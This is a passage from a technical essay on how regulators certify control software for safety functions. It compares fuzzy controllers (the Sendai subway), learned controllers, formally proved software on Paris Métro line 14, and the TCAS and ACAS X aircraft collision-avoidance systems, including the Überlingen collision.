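- In December 1985 test trains started on a section of the line itself, between Yaotome and Dainohara.
- On 30 January 1987 they started on the whole line.
- In May 1987 members of the public took trial rides, two months before the opening.

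Sendai City Transportation Bureau says staff repeated inspections and tests until opening day. The tests covered the tunnels, track, power supply and trains as well as the driving program. Neither the city's history of the subway nor Hitachi's articles mention a safety certificate or a separate safety assessment for the fuzzy controller.

Accounts of fuzzy logic often say, more specifically, that the authorities allowed the subway to operate after 300,000 simulations and 3,000 runs with empty trains. Togai's slides give both figures without a source. The number of runs is plausible. Over the 166 days between the first tests on the whole line and the opening, 3,000 runs would be about 18 a day, and the finished railway made 160 round trips each weekday. But the slides date the opening to 1986, a year too early, and some of their other figures are more favorable than Hitachi's. They list a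 10% saving in power, against 2 to 3% in Hitachi's simulation of the line. They also list a threefold improvement in stopping accuracy, which matches the simulation only for the largest error in one direction. The test figures may still be correct, but the city and Hitachi do not confirm them, and it is unclear which permission the slides mean.

The authorities also had experience with this arrangement. Kobe had opened a semi-automated subway in 1977, and in 1981 its Port Liner, a rubber-tyred line on an elevated track, began running without staff on board. By 1987, Japan had accepted computers as drivers for a decade, with ATC as a safeguard. Hitachi replaced PID with fuzzy rules in a device that already had a familiar role on the train.

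All of this fits the placement explanation well but does not rule out the others. However, no known document shows that an official read the program's rules or found a fault in them.

### Kilns, a reactor and cars

Cement plants used fuzzy controllers before railways did. A cement kiln is a long, slowly rotating steel tube in which a flame heats ground limestone and clay to about 1,450°C. Operators cannot see directly how well the material is burning, so they judge it from signs such as the force needed to turn the kiln and the oxygen left in the exhaust gas. Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard, of the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth, wrote the operators' practice down as fuzzy rules and described the resulting controller in 1982. It made the adjustments an operator would otherwise have made by hand, such as reducing the fuel slightly when the kiln was getting too hot.

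Mistakes at this level mostly cost money. Too little heat makes poor cement, and too much wastes fuel and wears out the kiln's brick lining. But if the fuel burns incompletely, carbon monoxide builds up in the exhaust gas, and a spark in an electrostatic dust filter can make it explode. Cement works guard against this by cutting the filter's high voltage when a gas analyser detects too much carbon monoxide. This cutoff works the same way whether a person, a PID controller or a fuzzy program sets the fuel rate.

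Approval also involved much less for a kiln than for a subway. A cement company could buy the controller, try it with an operator watching, and keep it if the kiln ran better, without needing a transport ministry or aviation authority to agree. The success of fuzzy kilns is therefore good evidence that the method worked, but little evidence of what a safety regulator would accept.

In the 1990s Da Ruan and colleagues at the Belgian nuclear research centre in Mol applied fuzzy control to BR1, an air-cooled research reactor that started up in 1956. They used fuzzy rules to regulate the reactor's power by moving its control rods, which is also ordinary control. A separate protection system remained responsible for shutting the reactor down in an emergency.

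The work on BR1 was also research and did not change how the reactor normally ran. Safety rules limited what the team could try on the reactor, so the team built a water-tank model to compare controllers more freely. BR1 therefore shows that a nuclear operator would allow fuzzy control in supervised experiments. A fuzzy shutdown system, which BR1 did not have, would be much stronger evidence that the nuclear industry accepted fuzzy logic, though BR1 is sometimes cited as proof of this.

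Togai's slides list dozens of Japanese uses of fuzzy logic, many of them harmless, including camera focusing, air conditioning and the choice of golf clubs. They also reproduce articles from the car industry's trade press, which give some indication of what happened when fuzzy logic came closer to a safety function. In one, the analyst Roger Steciak expected fuzzy logic to reach production cars within two or three years at most. Its main use in cars was to choose gears in an automatic transmission. Mazda was also testing it for collision avoidance, but Steciak expected that use to take up to ten years because the legal approvals would require extensive testing. Nissan had patented both a fuzzy transmission and fuzzy anti-lock brakes but had set no date for introducing either.

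Steciak made this forecast before any regulator had made a decision. Still, it suggests that people in the industry did not expect readable rules to make fuzzy logic easy to approve for safety functions. The technology was the same in both cases, so the difference between two years and ten came from what the controller would do.

None of the well-known fuzzy controllers has a published SIL certificate of its own or an aviation development level of A or B, so these cases are not evidence that regulators accepted fuzzy rules for safety functions. A less famous product may have a certificate, and car makers and defence companies publish little about their internal assessments.

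### Learned controllers in the same position

Fuzzy controllers that left protection to other equipment should be compared with learned controllers that do the same. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, used one such learned controller to run part of a distillation plant for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant, which now belongs to the chemical company ENEOS Materials, separates liquids by their boiling points. The controller had to keep a liquid at the right level and make the most of waste heat as the winter weather changed. Conventional control had not managed this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

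The software had learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and adjusting its numbers to favour higher-scoring actions. Engineers checked its decisions against records of past operation before they let it move real valves. Its algorithm uses kernel functions, which estimate the value of an action from its similarity to earlier examples, rather than a neural network. This difference matters little for approval, because the behaviour still comes from many fitted numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules.

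In March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials had adopted the controller for regular use and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. This figure comes from the seller and its customer, as the early figures on fuzzy trains came from Hitachi. The controller was meant to run the process well, and the announcements do not describe it as an emergency shutdown system or state a SIL for it.

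The learned controller's position closely resembles that of the fuzzy kiln controller. In both cases, engineers automated a job that operators had done by hand, the plant's owner decided whether to use the result, and ordinary control remained separate from protection. The learned controller came forty years later, but Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm only in 2018, so regulators did not hold it back for forty years.

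Neural networks were already in safety-related products by 2001, when Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University surveyed them for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Companies were selling networks for cancer screening and for fire detection in office buildings, and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved some of the medical devices. One of these, PAPNET, searched cervical smears that laboratory staff had passed as normal for abnormal cells they had missed, and a person still made the diagnosis.

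Fire detection is harder to reconcile with the placement explanation, because a network that decides whether sensor signals mean smoke or steam performs part of a safety function itself. People may notice a fire that it misses, and there may be sprinklers, but the alarm is still one of the protective measures. Some networks have therefore gained acceptance in safety functions. However, these products only recognised patterns and did not control a machine. Their makers could also test them on many real fires or smears, whereas testing a controller for an aircraft with unexpected damage is much harder.

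Owners in process control accepted both fuzzy and learned controllers for running a process, so they seem to have treated the two alike. Railways have no such pair to compare. The closest match to Sendai would be a neural network that drives passenger trains with a driver in the cab and independent ATC behind it. Sendai's history gives little reason to expect an authority to refuse such a network for having unreadable weights.

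The fuzzy controllers that were accepted and the neural ones that were rejected mostly had different jobs. The fuzzy program in Sendai could stop a train badly without causing a collision, but a bad command from the neural network on NASA's F-15 could endanger the aircraft at once. A fuzzy controller on the F-15 would have needed the same proof that it would not cause the loss of the aircraft.

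## What tracing and testing establish for written rules, and where they stop

Engineers who use a controller for a safety function have to show how it meets each safety requirement. With written rules, they can document which lines of code carry out a requirement and which tests check those lines, a practice called traceability. If readable rules made approval easier, the advantage should appear in traceability.

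### From a requirement to the code

Suppose a railway decides that no train may exceed the permitted speed by more than 5 km/h. The emergency brake takes up to a second to act, and the train can gain at most 3 km/h in that second, so the protection program has to react at 2 km/h over the limit. The designers also don't want a train to keep running when its speed is unknown. They write a software requirement: apply the emergency brake if the speed is more than 2 km/h above the limit or the speed sensor has failed. A programmer turns it into code:

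if (speed > limit + 2) or sensor_failed then apply_brake

A reviewer can follow the links in either direction. A reviewer who wonders why the code contains a 2 can trace it to the calculation about the brake, and from there to the railway's decision. If code traces to no requirement, the developers have to justify it or remove it, because it might do something nobody has considered.

DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, calls for these links at two levels of detail for more critical software. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to program from. Under EN 50716, the European railway standard, engineers break system requirements down into software requirements, an architecture and components, and verify the work as they go.

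DO-178C also has testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. If no test ran a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. The coverage criteria become stricter as the development assurance level (DAL) rises.

| DAL | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests for the brake line |
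|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement | 1 |
| B | Also both outcomes of every decision | 2 |
| A | Also every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself | 3 |

Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or". Two tests would be enough for level B: a speeding train with a failed sensor, which should brake, and a train within the limit with a working sensor, which should not. The faulty program passes both. Level A also needs a test with a speeding train and a working sensor, which the faulty program fails because it doesn't brake. A careful tester might have tried that case anyway, but level A requires it. This stricter testing is still practical, since a decision with ten conditions may need only 11 tests, although the conditions can combine in 1,024 ways.

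A single test runs all of the two-rule braking controller, so a reviewer learns little from coverage. Tracing still works well, because the reviewer can compare the 2 metres in the definition of "large" with the requirement. The reviewer can also show with simple arithmetic that the controller always adds between zero and one notch, since its output is a weighted average of 0 and 1.

### The same steps with a network

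The equivalent network has no part that corresponds to the rule for a large overshoot. Developers can link a requirement to the whole network or to some of the training data, but not to a single weight.

Coverage can be made to look better than it does with plain code, by treating each ReLU as a decision with two sides, on and off. Tests at overshoots of 0 and 3 metres then exercise both sides of both units. Now imagine that training had produced this network instead:

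output = 2·ReLU(e) − 2·ReLU(e − 0.5)

It gives 0 at 0 metres and 6 − 5 = 1 at 3 metres, so it passes both tests with full coverage. But at half a metre it adds a whole notch, four times as much as it should. The tests missed this mistake because neither used an overshoot at which one unit was on and the other off.

Fifty ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a million tests a second, trying each pattern once would take 36 years.

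That number is an upper limit, and a network with few inputs stays far below it. With two inputs, each unit in a single layer switches on along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 regions. Within each region the output is a flat surface, which three well-placed tests determine, so 3,828 tests could determine the whole function if the engineers first worked out where the regions are. With six inputs the limit is about 18 million regions. A camera image has far more than 50 inputs, so the limit is the full 2⁵⁰. The difficulty of testing a network therefore depends heavily on how many inputs its task requires.

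In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a better coverage measure for networks. It is the share of units that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that test sets built to raise neuron coverage found fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. For NASA's adaptive F-15 controller, engineers examined the behaviour rather than the code's structure. Ladkin quotes two of them, Nguyen and Jacklin, who described verifying such a controller by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs it in many randomly chosen situations. This can reveal failures, but a random sample can miss a rare one.

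### Why the railway standard is cautious

CENELEC, the European body that publishes EN 50716, circulated a draft amendment on AI in April 2026, which appears in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. It leaves the standard's technical requirements alone, including its grading of AI by safety integrity level, and adds guidance. Comments closed in June, and publication is planned for April 2027. The draft names four difficulties with machine learning and considers them hard because nobody can yet be confident that existing or emerging techniques will solve them:

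- *Training data.* Machine learning is useful where engineers can't specify a function completely in logic. The data then have to cover enough cases to make it unlikely that the system will meet one they don't represent.
- *Verification.* Engineers can't see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so they don't know what coverage their tests achieve. They also can't make up for this with static analysis, which means examining a program without running it.
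- *Validation.* The main benefit of a learned system is that it can handle cases its developers never defined. The same benefit makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function.
- *Adversarial attacks and missing causality.* A small change to an input can alter the answer, and a model may rely on a pattern that has nothing to do with the real cause.

Only the difficulty with verification is about readability, and the draft overstates that difficulty. Anyone with the file can see the weights, and researchers can prove some properties of trained networks. The difficulties with data and validation come from using examples in place of a specification, so they would remain even if training produced a page of readable rules.

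Under the draft, the programs that train and run a network are also ordinary software and would have to meet the standard in the usual way. Only the trained numbers lack an accepted method. CENELEC thinks the existing techniques will stay in use but need additions, which fits the explanation that methods are missing better than the claim that assessors can only trust what they can read.

### The proof behind Paris line 14

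The best-known success for written logic in rail is the safety software of line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998. The software contains no fuzzy rules and, unlike the fuzzy program in Sendai, protects the trains itself. The computers keep a map of which sections of track, called blocks, may contain a train, and send each automatic train a target, a point it must not pass.

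The manufacturer, Matra Transport International, developed the software with the B-method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial. Engineers first describe the software in set theory and logic, along with the properties it must always preserve. A simplified property for collisions is that two different trains never occupy the same block:

if t ≠ u, then block(t) ≠ block(u)

One operation might move train t into block b if b is empty. The engineers have to prove that if no two trains shared a block before the move, none do afterward. Pairs of trains that don't include t are where they were. Any other train u is outside b, because b was empty, and t is now in b, so t and u are in different blocks. This argument covers any number of trains on any track layout, which no set of tests could do. If the engineers had forgotten to require that b be empty, they couldn't have completed the proof.

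Each such task is a proof obligation. The engineers add detail in stages until a tool can translate the result into the programming language Ada. Each stage brings further obligations to show that the new version still does what the previous one did. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports about 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, all of which were proved. The Ada code and its data came to 150,000 lines. Matra dropped separate unit and integration tests and kept only tests of whole functions.

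Accounts of the errors found afterwards differ. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), written from the toolmaker's side, reports that nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, either in later tests or in more than 20 years of service. Boulanger and Gallardo describe separate checks by RATP, the Métro's public operator, which built its own models of the safety functions and ran more than 5,000 tests in simulation. RATP raised 400 criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions in three applications. The manufacturer corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the latest release.

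Both accounts could be true. RATP worked in parallel with the development, so it may have found the anomalies before the proofs were finished, or in parts that the proofs did not cover. In 1998 an RATP manager, Claude Hennebert, said more modestly that the software was "almost perfect the first time", a remark repeated in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). CLEARSY sells the B tools and had an interest in choosing a flattering quotation, but "almost perfect" still allows for some errors.

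The method has spread well beyond Paris. Leuschel (2024) reports in *Programming in B* that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom train control product whose code comes partly from B. This adoption shows that railways and their assessors accept the method, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

Line 14 only partly supports the readability explanation. Nobody can hold 115,000 lines of logic in mind, so the software isn't readable in Rudin's sense, and RATP didn't rely on anyone reading it through. The advantage came from a written specification with an exact meaning, which let engineers prove each step against the one before. Fuzzy rules also have an exact meaning, so engineers could in principle prove things about them in the same way, but there is no sign that anyone did this for Sendai.

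### A requirement that nobody wrote

RATP's 400 criticisms concerned the specifications. A proof doesn't help there, because a program can meet every requirement in a document that leaves out something important. The track data can also be wrong. When RATP worked backwards from the generated data to the original description of the line, it found what Boulanger and Gallardo call "a great many errors".

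A more serious gap contributed to an accident in Yokohama on 1 June 2019. A driverless train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the stop at the end of the track. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), 17 of the 25 passengers were injured.

The Board traced the accident to a break in the cable that carried the direction signal to the motor controller. Workers had installed the cable without enough protection, and vibration rubbed it against a steel rail inside the vehicle until its insulation wore through. Without the signal, the motor controller kept the last direction in its memory, the one in which the train had arrived. The automatic driving equipment in the station should have detected the error, but the train reported its direction from a different circuit, the one that selects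 the driving desk, which was working normally. The station equipment therefore treated the direction as correctly set. Nothing on the line could detect a train running backwards under these conditions.

The Board believes the operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the equipment manufacturer probably had not properly agreed on the design and its specifications, or looked hard enough for hazards beforehand. Its probable causes do not include a coding error. The danger came from combining the motor controller's memory, which is reasonable if the direction signal never fails, with reporting the direction from the desk circuit, which is reasonable if the two circuits always agree.

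A test plan based only on the written requirements could have missed this. If no requirement covers the loss of the direction signal, testers have no reason to test for it, and they can still reach full code coverage. Backward movement was also a foreseeable hazard, since the protection chip that Hitachi engineers described in 1986 already checked for it.

Readable logic is useful for investigation and repair, even though it did not prevent this accident. The investigators could follow each signal and explain why two devices disagreed about the same train. If a large neural network had chosen the direction, they could have replayed its inputs and seen the wrong answer, but they might have struggled to explain it.

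### Too many rules, or the wrong combination

Fuzzy rules are easiest to check when there are few of them. If an engineer describes each measurement with five labels, such as "far short", "short", "on target", "long" and "far long", and writes a rule for every combination, n measurements require 5ⁿ rules.

| Inputs | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 6 | 15,625 |

At a minute per rule, a reviewer would need about six and a half working weeks to read the rules for six inputs. The reviewer would also have to check how the rules combine, because neighbouring labels overlap. If two labels can apply to each input at once, up to 2⁶ = 64 rules affect a single command.

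Engineers can reduce the number of rules by splitting the controller into stages with two inputs each. Six inputs then need five stages and 125 rules, but the quantities passed between stages may have no obvious meaning. Hitachi's train controller needed few rules because it applied them to a predicted stopping point, but the reviewer then has to check the prediction formula as well.

Even a short list of sensible rules can make a machine behave badly. Control engineers call a system stable if it settles after a disturbance. Kazuo Tanaka and Michio Sugeno published an example in 1992 in which each rule gives the next deviation from the desired value:

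- Rule A: next = present − 0.5 × previous
- Rule B: next = −present − 0.5 × previous

If the present deviation is 1 and the previous one was 0, rule A alone gives 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 and so on, while rule B alone gives −1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 and so on. In both cases the deviation dies away. But if the rules alternate, starting with A, the deviations are 1, −1.5, −2, 2.75, 3.75 and −5.125, and they keep growing, so a reviewer who approved each rule separately would have approved an unstable system.

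Early fuzzy controllers, including Mamdani's, had no general method for ruling this out. Their developers relied on simulations and trials. In 1985 Tomohiro Takagi and Sugeno introduced rules that end in equations, like the two above, instead of words such as "brake harder". Tanaka and Sugeno could then give a condition for stability. Let x be the list of present and previous deviations, and let the matrix Aᵢ hold the numbers in rule i, so that the next x is Aᵢx. Engineers look for a single measure of the size of a disturbance,

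V(x) = xᵀPx

where the matrix P makes V positive for every x except zero. If every rule makes V smaller, then any weighted mixture of the rules makes it smaller as well, and the system settles. In matrix terms, AᵢᵀPAᵢ − P has to be negative definite for every rule. Computers can search for a suitable P. No such P exists for the example above, as its growing deviations show. In other cases a failed search proves nothing, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

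These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine, so they hold for the machine itself only as far as the model is accurate. They also make readable rules less important, since a proof about matrices works whether an engineer chose the numbers or they came from data. Takagi and Sugeno proposed their rules as a way of fitting models to measurements.

### Readable rules that came from data

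A fuzzy controller's rules can be readable without being entirely hand-written, although discussions of fuzzy control usually link the two. In a neuro-fuzzy system, a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a fuzzy controller, much as it would adjust the weights of a neural network. Jyh-Shing Roger Jang described a widely used version, ANFIS, in 1993. Training the braking controller this way might leave it with the rule "if the overshoot is large, add 0.98 notch", with an overshoot counting as fully "large" from 1.96 metres.

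A reviewer can read this rule and predict what it will do, but the 1.96 is no easier to justify than it was in the network. Training can also make the labels misleading, because "small" and "large" may end up covering nearly the same distances if nothing prevents it.

In the early 2000s, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed a solution they called the safety-critical artificial neural network. Engineers can translate the network's contents into fuzzy rules and back, and training may change the rules only within limits set by a safety analysis. One of their case studies was aircraft engine control.

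Suppose the braking controller's engineers let training move the point at which "large" holds fully only between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and keep the rules' outputs at 0 and 1 notch. At an overshoot of 1.5 metres, the command must then lie between 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 notch and 1 notch, whatever the training data contained. The engineers can trace the limits to a requirement, so they don't need to justify the exact value that training chose. This gives them a safety argument for the command, but not for the stability of the train's braking as a whole.

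A neuro-fuzzy controller would be a good test of what assessors object to. If they care mainly about readability, they should treat it like a hand-written fuzzy controller. CENELEC's draft suggests they might not, because it defines machine learning as software that learns its behaviour from training data, which includes neuro-fuzzy controllers. The problem of invisible structure wouldn't apply to a short list of learned rules, but the draft's points about data and validation would. Kurd and Kelly's design was research, so it doesn't show how an authority would decide.

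### When explicit knowledge needs new evidence

In symbolic AI, by contrast, people may write all of the knowledge by hand. An expert system, for example, stores facts and rules, and a separate program called the inference engine combines them to reach conclusions. If explicit knowledge were enough for approval, these systems should be able to use the existing route for software.

European aviation regulators do not assume this. In June, EASA (2026) widened its proposed guidance on AI to include symbolic AI alongside reinforcement learning, and it took comments until 12 August. The agency had started with learned systems, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes its November 2025 proposal as covering data-driven AI. EASA also listed logic- and knowledge-based AI among the "emerging technologies"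 for a September 2026 conference, although expert systems were in use by the 1980s.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the guidance's opening chapters, EASA distinguishes these systems from conventional programs, whose developers write every rule into the code and can trace it. Their inference engines draw conclusions that nobody wrote down, so EASA wants evidence that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, much as it wants evidence about training data. By this distinction, the two-rule braking controller would probably count as conventional software, because it always applies the same two rules in the same way.

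The problem grows with the number of rules that can affect one another. An advisory system for metro staff might have the rules "if a door may be obstructed, hold the train" and "if there is smoke in the tunnel, move the train to the next station". Each is sensible, and a reviewer could approve it in a minute. If both conditions hold, the result depends on how the inference engine resolves the conflict. A system with 500 rules has 124,750 pairs to consider, in addition to chains in which one rule's conclusion triggers another.

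Ladkin's view that standard methods mostly work on symbolic AI can hold even when engineers lack a specification of the right advice. They can still inspect the rules and analyse the inference engine, which is harder to do with a large network.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, examined this problem for NASA in a 1988 report, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*. He separated the ordinary requirements on an AI program, such as its interfaces and response time, from requirements on its competence. Developers often can't write down in advance everything an expert would recommend, so they can judge whether a program reaches the desired competence only by running trials and comparing it with experts. But Rushby thought they should also define a minimum competence, the worst performance the system is allowed, and check it much more rigorously.

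A minimum requirement for the metro adviser might be that it never recommends moving a train while a door is open. Engineers can trace this requirement to a hazard, test whether the adviser meets it, and perhaps prove that no combination of rules violates it, without specifying the best advice for every emergency. They could write the same requirement for a neural network.

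## Aircraft collision avoidance by written rules, computed table and neural network

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems from hand-written rules, from a computed table and, as an experiment, from neural networks. All three use similar measurements for the same purpose, so comparing them tests whether approval depends on the task. If it does, authorities should judge all three in much the same way.

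### What the pilot hears

Air traffic control normally keeps airliners at least three miles apart, or 1,000 feet apart in height. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for when this fails. It sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft once a second and calculates their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. The US Congress made TCAS compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people, and large passenger and cargo aircraft now carry it worldwide.

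*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes the two alerts given by TCAS II, the main version. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, a voice says "traffic, traffic" and the pilots start looking for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, a "resolution advisory" to climb, descend or limit vertical speed follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. TCAS never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are too inaccurate.

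The timing depends on tau, the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II, between 5,000 and 10,000 feet the first alert comes when tau falls to 40 seconds and the second, the resolution advisory, when it falls to 25. Two aircraft at the same height in that range, 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, have a tau of 30 seconds. Their pilots have already heard "traffic, traffic", and the resolution advisory is about five seconds away.

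This rule fails when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At half a nautical mile and a closing speed of 20 knots, tau is 90 seconds, so the aircraft could come dangerously close without an alert. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, 0.55 nautical miles at these altitudes. Any aircraft within that distance counts as too close, whatever its closing speed. The logic contains many such special cases.

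To choose a direction, TCAS calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended. Both calculations assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates moderately to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS generally picks the direction that leaves more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, they coordinate by radio so that one climbs and the other descends.

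### A specification that outsiders could read

The collision avoidance logic first existed as about 300 pages of pseudocode, which is text written like a program. The standard containing it dated from 1983 and needed six extensive revisions. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) explain in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* that the FAA found certification difficult because nobody had written down real requirements. In 1990 a committee of industry and government began to write them in English, while Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, tried a formal version as an experiment. The committee adopted the formal version and abandoned its own.

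The formal specification describes TCAS as a set of states, with tables of true and false conditions for moving between them. For example, another aircraft stops being a "threat" if it reports that it is on the ground. Aviation experts who knew little or nothing about software could read the specification and find errors in it. This is good evidence from a real safety function that readable rules are valuable.

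The rules still came without a statement of their purpose, so the people responsible for TCAS were trying to reconstruct the reasons for past decisions from old memos and colleagues' memories. Leveson's group first built a simple model, but had to complicate it to match errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode, because equipment already in use had been certified against that pseudocode.

### The collision over Überlingen

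Version 7 of TCAS II contained more than 300 changes. Chludzinski (1999) evaluated it at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in about two million simulated encounters. A main goal was to study new logic for reversing the advice when both aircraft had TCAS.

That logic failed over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. Errors at the air traffic control centre had let a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Russian Tu-154 airliner come too close. A controller told the Russian crew to descend, but before the controller had finished, TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided about 35 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

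A reversal would have directed the Boeing to climb and probably saved both aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm explain that only the aircraft with the lower transponder address, the Russian one, could start a reversal. Its TCAS calculated the separation as if the crew were obeying the order to climb, so the separation looked adequate until the last few seconds. A reversal also required a vertical separation of at least 100 feet, to stop the advice from changing just as two aircraft crossed. These two stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically throughout, so the Boeing's TCAS could not have reversed the advice even with the lower address.

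Each rule is easy to read and has a sensible reason behind it, but the rules relied on a mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond. When Lincoln Laboratory monitored the Boston area in 2005 and 2006, only 13% of responses to a climb advisory were as prompt and strong as assumed. In 63% of cases pilots went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the wrong way, sometimes because they could see the other aircraft. The European air safety organisation Eurocontrol estimated that the situation at Überlingen arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and would cause a collision about once every four years.

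Version 7.1, published in 2008, checks whether the aircraft is moving as advised, and it can reverse the advice within 100 feet. It also replaced the spoken advice "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The correct response to the old advice was always to reduce the vertical speed, but EUROCONTROL had found up to 23 cases a year in which pilots responded wrongly, some by increasing it. EUROCONTROL later found through monitoring that some pilots overreacted to the new advice.

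Even with these faults, TCAS has been very effective. The FAA's safety studies estimated that it would cause some near-collisions but cut the total by more than 90%. Readable rules helped people find and repair the faults, though in this case only after an accident.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

The successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules for choosing advice with a table of numbers. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how Lincoln Laboratory developed it. Engineers first write a probabilistic model of how the aircraft and their pilots will behave. They then assign a large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to alerts, reversals and other disturbances. A computer works out which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each state.

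The method is called dynamic programming, and it works backwards from the moment of the possible collision. If V₀ is the cost of ending in a given state, the cost with k steps left is

Vₖ(state) = the lowest, over all actions, of [cost of the action + average of Vₖ₋₁ over the possible next states]

where the average weights each next state by its probability.

In a toy version with two states, two approaching aircraft are either "level", at the same height, or "apart", at safely different heights. If they are level, the chance that they are still level one step later is 70% without an alert and 20% with one. If they are apart, the chance that they become level in that step is 10% without an alert and zero with one. Each alert carries a penalty of 20. If the aircraft are level when the steps run out, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100.

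| Steps left | State | Cost of silence | Cost of an alert | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40 | Alert |
| 1 | Apart | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 20 + 0 = 20 | Silence |
| 2 | Level | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 | 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 36 | Silence |
| 2 | Apart | 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Silence |

The rows for two steps use the best costs from the rows for one step, which are 40 and 10. With two steps left, waiting is better even when the aircraft are level, because they may drift apart and there is still time for an alert. The calculation produces this delay without a written rule about waiting. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar delay in a simplified version of ACAS X, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

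The penalties set the balance between safety and nuisance alerts. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, the best action for level aircraft with two steps left becomes an alert, which has a penalty of 80, compared with 160 for staying silent. But with one step left, the system would also alert aircraft that were already apart.

The real table covers up to 10 million states and takes up roughly 300 megabytes. A desktop computer can calculate it in about ten minutes. On board, the system estimates once a second where the aircraft might be, looks up the matching entries and weights them by probability.

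A table calculated this way is the best one for its model, but the model may be wrong. Suppose pilots respond so badly that an alert actually leaves the toy aircraft level 60% of the time. With one step left, the expected penalty is then 80 for an alert and 70 for silence, yet the table still recommends the alert. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots depart from the single response that a table assumes. ACAS X's model therefore includes many possible pilot delays. The assumption that failed at Überlingen was part of the TCAS rules, whereas ACAS X's engineers state their assumptions as probabilities, which they can compare with radar records and change.

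### Test results and approval

Most TCAS alerts come from safe flights. In US monitoring, 51% of resolution advisories involved aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other in good visibility. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in simulation, ACAS X had a 47% lower risk of collision than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts overall and 56% fewer in these encounters. However, it gave 38% more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, because its model didn't include such approaches.

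These are the developers' own figures from 2012, before the design was final. The tests behind them were varied:

- The team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded by radar.
- It generated others from a statistical model of US airspace.
- It simulated particular procedures, such as parallel approaches, with and without mistakes by pilots and air traffic controllers.
- It reused the rare and difficult encounters that had served as stress tests for TCAS.

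After each round the team adjusted the logic and ran the tests again. The tests eventually totalled "billions of virtual test flight hours", according to *ACAS X* by MGHPCC, the computing centre that hosted some of this work.

In October 2018, RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe issued standards for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. RTCA's was DO-385, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, and EUROCAE's was ED-256, *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality*. The FAA's technical standard order TSO-C219, which sets the minimum standard for the equipment, took effect on 28 February 2020. In March 2022 the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment, and the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which added ACAS X to the international standards from November that year.

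The equipment arrived after the standards. FAA slides from March 2022 or later list no certified ACAS Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe approved the system for its airspace in March 2025 and that airlines are now installing it when they renew their avionics. A separate standard, DO-386, covers ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft, according to ARINC's *Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022).

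### Forty-five networks in place of a table

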